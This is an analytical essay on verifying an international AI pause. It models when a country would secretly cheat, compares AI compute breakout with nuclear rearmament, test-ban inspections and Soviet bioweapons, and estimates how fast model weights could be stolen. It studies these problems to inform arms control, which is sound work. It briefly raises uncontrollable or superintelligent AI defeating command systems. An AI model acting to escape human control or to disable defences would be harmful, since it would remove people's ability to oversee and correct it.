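A follower that does its own research doesn't slow down as the gap closes, and it benefits fully from every new chip. The follower in the last row has as much compute as the leader. It needs less than six months to make up a six-month lag because it has more chips now than the leader had at the same stage. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main case. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement with this follower would become possible.

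The second and third rows may be closer to the real rivalry. In Plan A, China has about a tenth of America's compute before the deal. If it used those chips as productively as America does, its research would move about 32% as fast, and the agreement would last roughly six months.

If the two countries are equally capable, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so a window based on catching up has zero length. Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country racing at full speed makes in its first six months, the agreement is never worth signing. If it equals the progress made in the first 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it equals the first 18 months' progress, until month 22.8.

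The leader might cheat too. In the main case, the follower always has 12 months to respond, even though the leader's chips are also multiplying. If a cheating leader instead needs 12 months of full-speed progress at first and less as its compute grows, the follower's time to respond runs out first, and the date moves up to month 12.4. The shorter of the two windows therefore limits the value of an agreement between unequal rivals.

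Unequal stakes can shorten the agreement further. If the leader expects 55% of the control after a race, instead of half, the agreement lasts until month 10.8, and at 60% it lasts only until month 2.9. The follower then has more reason to cheat, because it gets a smaller share from cooperating but still gets everything if it cheats successfully. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country that is behind could offer concessions to persuade the leader to sign. In Gan's model, the leader might have to offer the concessions instead, since the follower has less to lose from breaking the agreement.

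### The older argument about rearmament races

Nuclear strategists have long argued over a similar problem. If countries gave up their nuclear weapons but could all rebuild them quickly, the threat of rebuilding might keep the peace or start a race.

Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the hopeful view to a 1946 American report that proposed spreading internationally run nuclear plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so nobody would gain a monopoly. In 1984 the writer Jonathan Schell proposed abolishing nuclear weapons but letting countries keep a regulated ability to rebuild them, so that "factory would deter factory".

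The economist Thomas Schelling thought that such a world would be very unstable. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he treated "having the bomb" as a matter of degree, best judged by how many weapons a country could make by what date. He expected a dozen or so countries to keep plans for rebuilding at a moment's notice, along with lists of each other's facilities to destroy. In a crisis, each would want to move first, because the first country with a few weapons could use them to stop everybody else. He also expected any responsible government to keep some bomb material hidden and to assume that others were doing the same.

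Unequal speeds make this worse. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, published on Ford's website, a country that expects to rebuild more slowly has a reason to start earlier in a crisis, and whichever country is winning has a reason to attack the other's effort before it succeeds. Suppose one country needs 12 months and its rival needs six. To finish at the same time, the slower country has to start six months before its rival does, when there is no violation by the rival to detect, so better monitoring can't remove the incentive to start early.

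Schelling's critics replied that governments would be more careful than this. In *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2009) accepts that the ability to rearm threatens stability in a crisis, but adds that it can also preserve stability, since each country knows that others may follow if it rushes to rearm. This depends on monitoring good enough that no country can start rearming undetected. Sagan also expects tougher enforcement, because major powers without arsenals of their own would find even small violations frightening.

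*Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) disputes how much a government would gain by racing for nuclear weapons. A few of them can destroy cities but are poor at defeating armies, so a government would weigh the costs before racing. Bollfrass also thinks the major powers would never have disarmed unless they already believed this.

Gan's game helps show what the two sides disagree about. Even with enough monitoring, it has two stable outcomes: both countries comply if each expects the other to comply, and both race if each expects the other to cheat. Governments would prefer to buy the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, but at that level a country certain of its rival's honesty does just as well by cheating as by complying, so the slightest suspicion makes cheating the better choice.

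More monitoring makes the agreement less fragile. With Gan's payoffs and a 12-month window for each side, 0.04 findings a month would make honesty worthwhile for a country that thought its rival was at least 64% likely to comply. At 0.0556 findings a month, the most the countries would pay for, the required likelihood falls to about 36%. If governments are as suspicious as Schelling expected, choosing the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would save money but put the agreement at risk. By month 18.9, that level is also the most the countries will pay for, so they will no longer buy extra monitoring to make the agreement less fragile.

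Readiness to restart is a harder problem, because the staff, chips and plans that let a country restart within days would also let it cheat with little preparation. Gan counts a quick restart purely as a benefit, since it lets the honest country respond sooner. But a rival would have trouble telling which use the country intended, which would recreate the nervous world Schelling described. Sagan's answer is monitoring that would reveal any restart, but this works better for declared data centres than for hidden ones.

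### What the dates depend on

Gan chose the payoffs without evidence on how governments value survival or control, and small changes to them matter. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the critical window would be 8.6 months and the agreement would last about 12 months instead of 18.9.

The risks in the game are also much milder than those in the scenario behind it, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3%. With the scenario's figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to race becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

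Aarne and Petrie's simpler game leaves out this problem. They assume that winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the first country to cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth twice as much as the agreement, the threshold would be 56%. In their formula, more danger always makes the agreement more stable, because they assume the other country will race once it discovers the cheating. Gan lets that country choose, and it might decide not to race if the danger is great enough.

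Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the agreement would last until month 10.9. Another assumption is that an honest pause stops all progress in AI methods. If some research continued and leaked, as the evidence on algorithmic efficiency suggests it might, a cheater could catch up even sooner. And in the model every finding is true and everybody believes it, so governments never face false alarms or argue over ambiguous evidence.

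The model's most awkward assumption is that the follower slows down after catching up, because it has nobody left to learn from and its own research is slow. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader, suspecting nothing, waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader after a year. But the leader then restarts with three years' worth of new chips and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, in month 39.6.

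A breakout by this follower is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance if the follower could use its better AI against the leader before the leader restarts. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader has little to fear from this follower. The follower still has to worry that the leader could race to the finish in secret. On Gan's figures, monitoring could deter that until month 22.8.

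## Where the comparison with nuclear breakout holds and where it fails

In Gan's model, a breakout ends when one country catches up with another, so the end point depends on where the leader stopped. The Iran negotiators had a firmer end point because they knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. Some critics of AI treaties think differences like this make nuclear methods useless for AI, while defenders think the methods carry over if governments prepare for the differences.

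### What the two technologies share

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Both facilities are expensive to build, can serve peaceful or harmful purposes, and have a capacity that outsiders can quantify. That capacity largely determines how long an enrichment plant would take to turn reactor fuel into bomb material, and how long a data centre would take to get from a permitted model to a forbidden one.

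Chips even have one advantage, which is that some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each item on the main international list of nuclear goods with civilian uses has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what developers are doing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities, but agree that both depend on finite physical inputs that few countries control.

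The nuclear inspection record is also better than people often assume. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest inspection system for each kind of treaty has had no known major failure. Earlier and weaker systems failed, and Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection.

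The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states, and in three of them it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. There is therefore precedent for an AI treaty that relies on such tips to find hidden data centres. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than checks that states have already managed.

### How much compute is enough

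Experts disagree about whether a bomb needs 7 or 16 kg of weapon-grade uranium, a difference of about a factor of two. For AI, nobody can rule out that the equivalent estimate is wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. An error that large could turn the 289-day run in the earlier examples into one of 29 days or almost eight years.

Such evidence does not justify promising a year's warning under any treaty. Breakout time is still useful for comparing two sets of limits, as it was with the Iran deal, because halving the number of chips doubles the length of the training run whichever figure is right.

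The compute required to reach a given AI capability also falls every year, while a bomb takes as much enrichment work today as it did in 2015, so an estimate of AI breakout time needs a date.

### Ordinary chips with ordinary uses

A civilian reactor can run without bomb-grade uranium, so an inspector who finds some has good reason for alarm. Klyman and Piliero point out that AI has no such dividing line, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Unlike chips, nuclear work also leaves traces that routine inspections can detect, as Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) notes.

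There are also far more AI chips than there were centrifuges. Iran would have needed every centrifuge the 2015 deal let it run to make one bomb in about a year, while the 289-day training run needs only about 0.5% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips.

These differences mostly lengthen detection time. A cap on training compute partly makes up for the lack of a line between civilian and military use, because exceeding the cap is a violation whatever the purpose. But inspectors need access to the data centre to know that a developer has exceeded the cap.

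Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote that part of the article.) They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead. Watching exports is easier than counting chips inside a hostile country, but it still requires knowing where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement has gaps.

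They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. Another critique, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, likewise describes export controls as a way to gain time before competitors catch up. So even people who reject the nuclear comparison still ask how long a rival would need to catch up.

### Breakout by theft

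Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union still had to build plants to make the bomb material. Sastry and colleagues note that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to get one. By contrast, the weights of a trained AI model are the finished product, and a thief would need only a few chips to run them.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could be copied over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in under ten minutes. Limiting leaks to a few thousand bits a second, as Cankaya suggests, would stretch this to years. Plan A relies on the same defence and adds searches for storage drives, according to *Introducing Plan A*.

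Breakout time is therefore the time needed to train a forbidden model or the time needed to steal one, whichever is shorter. If no such model exists, the estimate based on training holds. Once such a model exists anywhere, including in a government laboratory exempt from the treaty, the estimate could drop from months to minutes, which is a strong argument against exemptions.

### What a first success is worth

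AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. If that is right, no single point counts as breakout, and any treaty limit is somewhat arbitrary. But AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting advantage. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers whether superintelligence could disable an enemy's command systems and defeat every cyber defence.

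A country's first bomb has never given it a decisive advantage over a rival that already had many. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads, so a side that secretly deployed another 50 would have increased its deployed arsenal by only about 3%. Inspectors could miss a violation of that size without serious consequences. If the first superintelligence is decisive, a single missed violation could settle the outcome, so the chance of detection has to be much higher than arms-control treaties normally require.

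However, the advantage might take time to use. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The rival could still threaten nuclear retaliation during those years, so the actual time to respond might be longer than the warning margin. The extra time wouldn't help if nobody could control the AI.

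The Iran deal also had a different balance of power. Iran had no bomb, and the countries enforcing the deal were far stronger. The United States and China would enforce an AI treaty on each other, and both may already be close to the forbidden capability. The American-Soviet arms treaties were between equals, but Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both sides had nuclear forces that could survive an attack. Data centres that a rival can easily destroy give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

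### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

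Neither number came from a scientific calculation. Suppose seismometers left 100 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. If ten of the tremors were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 27% and 53%. A seismologist could work out these figures, but couldn't say whether 27% was enough for the United States to sign. That depended on how much cheating the US government would risk, and on how much spying by inspectors the Soviet Union would tolerate.

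The two sides of the American debate also used the science selectively. A test in a large underground cavity sends out weaker seismic waves. Opponents of the ban assumed that a cheater could easily test this way, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Daley expects similar arguments about how large a secret AI training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly and with what probability, and an opponent could always describe one more way to cheat.

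Better monitoring may not settle the argument, because records that prove a data centre obeyed the rules may also reveal how fast a laboratory works or how much computing a country could mobilise in a war. A government might share less as its rival's AI gets better at analysing such records, which would leave the rival with more doubts about compliance. Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions harden. Scientists did this for a later test ban treaty, but it took them two decades.

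### The biological weapons parallel

Nuclear weapons may be the wrong precedent for small AI projects. Daley, drawing on the scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter could produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley puts large computing clusters somewhere between the two.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 with no inspectors, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, much of it through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The US government raised its suspicions the next year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik,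 the first senior scientist to reveal the programme, defected in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

This is discouraging for anyone counting on informers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and if each had the 0.2% yearly chance of informing assumed in earlier examples, a staff of 30,000 would produce its first informer within about a week. Fourteen years without a senior defector suggests a rate hundreds of times lower, or about 30 times lower if only 1,000 people understood what the work was for. One case can't establish the rate, and other people may have informed in secret, but 0.2% looks optimistic for a closed state.

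The Soviet case is a poor guide to an AI agreement with inspectors, because the treaty had none. It is a better guide to work that needs little equipment, such as research on training methods. Large training runs could also become more like biological work as they need fewer chips. If algorithmic efficiency rises 1.9-fold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 in about three and a half years. A data centre with 10,000 chips is close to the smallest that satellites can reliably spot.

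### Alternatives to a single breakout time

One alternative is to give a range of breakout times. The table uses 100,000 chips, an average detection time of 120 days and a 60-day response.

| Compute the capability requires | Breakout time | Chance of stopping the project in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | None |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 85% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 7.9 years | Almost 100% |

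If the three cases are equally likely, the overall chance is about 62%, compared with 85% under the middle estimate. Instant detection would raise it only to 67%, because in the first case the response alone takes too long. Cutting the stock to 10,000 chips would raise the overall chance to 95%. A government that looked only at the middle estimate could easily spend its money on inspectors when bargaining for fewer chips would help more.

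A treaty could set a target for the chance of stopping a project in time, rather than for breakout time. Negotiators would then have to state how much risk they accept, as their predecessors did in 1963.

Researchers already use a similar measure for nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a contest between technologies that help states build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. In its most dangerous scenario, where AI advances quickly and states take advantage of weak detection, the chance of an undetected nuclear breakout within ten years is 76%. A very large investment in detection reduces it to about 59%. In a milder scenario, the same kind of investment reduces it from about 30% to 12%. These numbers depend on the scenarios' assumptions, but a government can use them to estimate how much spending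 on detection would reduce the risk, which it can't do with a breakout time alone.

A probability can also include the risk that the agreement collapses. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis gives Plan A roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If there were also an independent 10% chance of a successful secret project, the chance of at least one of these happening would be about 53%. Halving the risk from secret projects would lower the total to 51%, while halving the risk of collapse would lower it to 32%.

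Governments could also agree to a rule that doesn't require estimating the dangerous level. Daley describes a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without any cap. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar rule based on the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which requires each side to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Either rule would reduce the risk of surprise and give inspectors practice. But a country could legally train a dangerous model if it announced the run first, so these rules would suit governments that care more about being warned than about limiting training.
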